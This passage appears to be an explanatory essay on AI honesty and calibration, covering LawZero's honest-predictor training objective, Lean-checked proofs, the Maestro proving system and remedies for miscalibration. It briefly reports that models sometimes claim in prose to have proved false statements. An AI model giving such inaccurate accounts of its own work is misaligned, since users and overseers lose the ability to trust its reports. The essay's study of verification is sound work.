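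Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require a training penalty J that is zero for exactly one set of answers:

J(Q) = 0 if and only if Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for every query.

Here Q is the Predictor, and P is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad starting distribution and all of the data. An earlier version of the plan, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), described the same goal as a unique correct probability for every query. For a proven theorem, that probability is 1, which the Predictor can approach but not reach in training because its outputs stay strictly between 0 and 1.

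The Predictor's probabilities would also have to be consistent with its own explanations. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that bear on a question, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each. For a conjecture, one statement might be that a certain proof sketch works. Suppose the Predictor gives the sketch a 0.3 probability of working, and gives the conjecture a probability of 1 if the sketch works and 0.5 if it doesn't. The conjecture's probability should then be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. If the Predictor answers 0.9 when asked about the conjecture directly, J penalises the inconsistency.

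In mathematics, the target P is omniscient because it gives every deductive consequence of the data a probability of 1. Working out these consequences can take a great deal of computation, so Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to remain unsure of many of them. They prove that with enough training it will rarely be highly confident where P is not. But the proof assumes that training brings the Predictor close to P on nearly all queries, and achieving that is most of the difficulty. Their proposal does not include a trained system. It specifies what the software that sorts facts from reports must do, but gives no algorithm for it.

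### Replacing confidence with proof

In mathematics, a user can sometimes avoid relying on the model's confidence by asking for a proof that a computer can check. Li, Shui and colleagues (2026) observe in *MAESTRO* that models now produce so much complex work that experts find it increasingly hard to audit by hand. If the proof is written in Lean, an expert can concentrate on the statement being proved while Lean's kernel checks the steps.

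When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and any assumptions written into the statement, provided the kernel works correctly. The user still has to check that the proof has no gaps, because Lean lets people mark a missing step with a placeholder or add axioms. Khaitan and colleagues, who had an AI model attempt 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, confirmed that none of their 13 Lean files contains placeholders or added axioms.

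The formal statement may still differ from the one a mathematician had in mind. One of the conjectures concerned a type of generalised surface in which every sheet counts a whole number of times. The version the model worked on left out this condition, and the model found a counterexample made of stacked planes with fractional weights. Lean correctly accepted the counterexample, but it does not apply to the original conjecture.

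Khaitan and colleagues had tried to guard against mismatches by having one model translate each Lean statement back into English and another compare the result with the source. This caught a draft in which a missing relation would have made an assumption impossible to satisfy. Such an assumption makes a theorem true but worthless, like "every even number that is odd is prime". The second model nevertheless judged all 13 final statements faithful, including the one about fractional weights and another that answered only a faulty wording of the problem. Experts, by contrast, had vetted the wording for the Riemann hypothesis.

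A proof can also rest on assumed inputs, as some of these do because Mathlib has gaps. The study's abstract mentions assumed inputs for "a couple of questions", but its appendix lists assumptions, or formulas built in as definitions, for all nine conjectures it counts as solved. Only the counterexamples outside those nine were essentially free of them.

An assumed input may not be a serious weakness if it is a standard theorem, but the user should account for it when judging how certain the conclusion is. Doubts about the inputs add up, like doubts about the side premises of a proof, so three inputs with a credence of 0.95 each guarantee a credence of only 0.85 in the conclusion.

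Maestro, the October 2026 system that Li, Shui and colleagues describe, applies the same standard to refutations. It sends several AI agents to work on parts of a proof, while another agent reads their reports and revises the plan. If an agent flags the target as possibly false, the system tries to prove the negation and also looks for a countermodel, a concrete example that satisfies every assumption but violates the conclusion. For "every prime is odd", the number 2 is a countermodel. The system counts a refutation only if Lean accepts the proof of the negation or the countermodel against the original statement. Otherwise it reports the claim as unverified.

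Maestro, using Claude Opus 5 without web access, proved 34 of 48 theorems from recent research papers, refuted two and left 12 unresolved. The same model working as an ordinary coding agent proved 19. Maestro comes close to the cautious policy described earlier, in which a model is nearly certain only of what it has proved or refuted. Models sometimes claim in ordinary prose to have proved false statements, but Lean would reject such proofs unless the formal statement was wrong.

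Refutations can also expose errors in how a statement was written in Lean. Maestro with Claude Opus 5 proved 589 of 600 statements about software and refuted the other 11. The statements came from projects that people had already verified, so the 11 refuted statements probably had errors in their Lean versions.

In another task, Claude Opus 5 wrote a standard algorithm for network flows that passed every test. Maestro then found a network on which the program violated its specification, because the specification treated duplicate connections differently than textbooks do. The system rewrote the program and proved that the new version met the specification. It had to treat the specification as fixed, so any mistake there would have carried over into the verified program.

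### Contradiction, miscalibration and error

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a false conjecture and 0.3 to its negation. Each remedy changes these numbers differently.

| Remedy | Credence in the conjecture | Credence in its negation | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.30 | Nothing |
| Move to the nearest coherent pair | 0.80 | 0.20 | The contradiction |
| Then adjust to the model's record | 0.60 | 0.40 | The miscalibration |
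| Check a refutation in Lean | 0 | 1 | The error |

The third row assumes that only 60% of the statements to which the model gives 0.8 are true. Adjusting for this makes the model's confidence right on average, but the model still favours the false conjecture. A consistency check alone would have left the first row's numbers unchanged and warned the user not to rely on them. If someone could reach the minimum of LawZero's objective, the result would be the last row for anything that follows from the data.

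The remedies that fix less can be used on more subjects. A user can check a model's answers for contradictions on any subject, including events decades away. Adjusting a model's certainty to match its record requires similar questions with known answers, and the correction that Ma and colleagues fitted on hard arithmetic made the same model worse calibrated on easy problems. Proof requires a precise statement and a person or program that can find the argument, which Maestro could not do for a quarter of those recent theorems. A forecast of tomorrow's weather cannot be proved, so a forecaster has to rely on coherence and a good record.
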